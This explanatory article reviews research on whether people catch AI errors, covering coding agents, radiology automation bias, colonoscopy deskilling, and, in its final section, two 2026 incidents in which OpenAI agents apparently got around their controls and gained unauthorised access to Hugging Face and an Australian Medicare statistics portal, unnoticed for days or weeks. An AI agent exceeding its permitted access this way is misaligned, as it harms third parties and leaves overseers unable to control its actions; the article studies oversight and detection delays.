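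Earlier studies of coding assistants had mixed results, so it is hard to say that AI assistance generally makes code less secure. Mousavi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with an AI assistant and were more likely to overestimate its security. In another experiment, critical security bugs increased by at most 10%, and in a third, Copilot improved security on complex problems. Nothing in these results suggests that developers reliably notice the flaws an assistant leaves in their code.

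### Knowing about a danger and looking for it

Some programmers know what can go wrong but don't check for it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini coding agent. The engineers chose from three tasks that didn't mention security but contained a security problem or an opportunity to create one. None of the 14 asked for secure code in their first prompt, although they had just discussed security. Another passage in the paper gives the number who didn't ask as 12. Only two engineers caught a flaw not mentioned in the task.

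One of the two noticed that the agent's program took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing a number. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it described attacks that could overload the program. Asking the agent takes little effort, but it works only if the agent answers honestly.

Many of the engineers said they didn't fully trust the AI with security, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Some compared it to a junior colleague whose work they had to check. But the engineers did not consistently check its work during the coding task, which is another case where low trust did not reduce reliance. One engineer admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools", and said he no longer read the code line by line. Another was satisfied with his result in the study but said he wouldn't have accepted it in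 his job, so the low stakes probably explain some of the lapses.

Bappy and colleagues argue that AI has moved security work from writing code to reviewing it, where security competes with deadlines. Their interviews support this account, but no engineer did the same task without AI, so the study can't show how much of the change AI caused. They also report that experience did not predict who caught the flaws. Only two of the 14 participants caught them, so the study could have detected only a very large effect of experience.

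Several engineers had developed their own precautions. One had removed his agent's permission to write files after it kept making changes he hadn't intended. Another wrote a configuration file of rules for the agent before giving it any work, and a third preferred to review proposed changes one at a time. Limiting what an agent can do still works when the programmer is tired, but reviewing every change requires attention, which Anthropic's testers were losing by their fiftieth prompt.

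### Automation bias in radiology

Medicine has a longer record of experiments on whether professionals catch a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment behind the sharp fall in radiologists' accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

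Later work suggests that experience can protect people better than it did in that study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. They read 20 cases with and without AI. The table gives their ratings of scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, next to the mammogram results.

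| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Same scans, with a false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans were as likely to call a scan unremarkable after a false alarm from the AI as they were without AI. However, each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 ratings, and reading them with AI differed from the mammogram task. A false alarm on a brain scan marks a place that an expert can examine and dismiss, while a wrong rating for a whole mammogram doesn't mark one and may be harder to reject.

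Changing one's mind after seeing AI output is not always automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents changed their rating of a mammogram, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI. Those residents may have become more confident without looking at the image again, which would make an error harder to correct later.

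### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who use AI for long enough might also become worse at working without it. This effect, called deskilling, would make them less able to catch the AI's errors. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, their detection rate in examinations without AI was 28.4% before they began using AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, might explain the drop.

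Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with an AI system that pointed out possible growths, and after the hospitals and clinic removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

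| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their later rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting improvement, because the difference from the first phase almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Doctors who had found more growths from the start did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly.

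The Norwegian results make a large and rapid loss of skill less likely, but they don't exclude a smaller one. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Most of the doctors did only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI, and someone who uses it for years might lose more skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to show much about lasting effects. The study also counted growths of a certain size, not specifically the kinds most likely to become cancer.

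### How long unauthorised actions went unnoticed

Reviewers of code and scans know that they have something to check, but when an agent acts without asking, people have to notice afterwards what it did. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long this can take. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

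| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | From 8 July, with the intrusion on 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July (suspicious activity), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | August |
| OpenAI informed the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September |

The July dates come from OpenAI's August incident report, except the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July, which comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity 11 days after the agents began getting around their controls. By then Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced the attack, so it detected the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

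The Australian incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June, and Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the company learned of it in August. That is a delay of at least six weeks. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Officials read the email the next day, but the responsible minister did not hear of it until 17 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister complains that the company took "way too long" to inform the government.

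These dates show that people did not notice the agents' actions for days or weeks, not that the agents deceived anyone. OpenAI found the Medicare access during a review of its models' behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack, so the delay might have been longer without that attack. Any average delay will also leave out actions that nobody has noticed yet.
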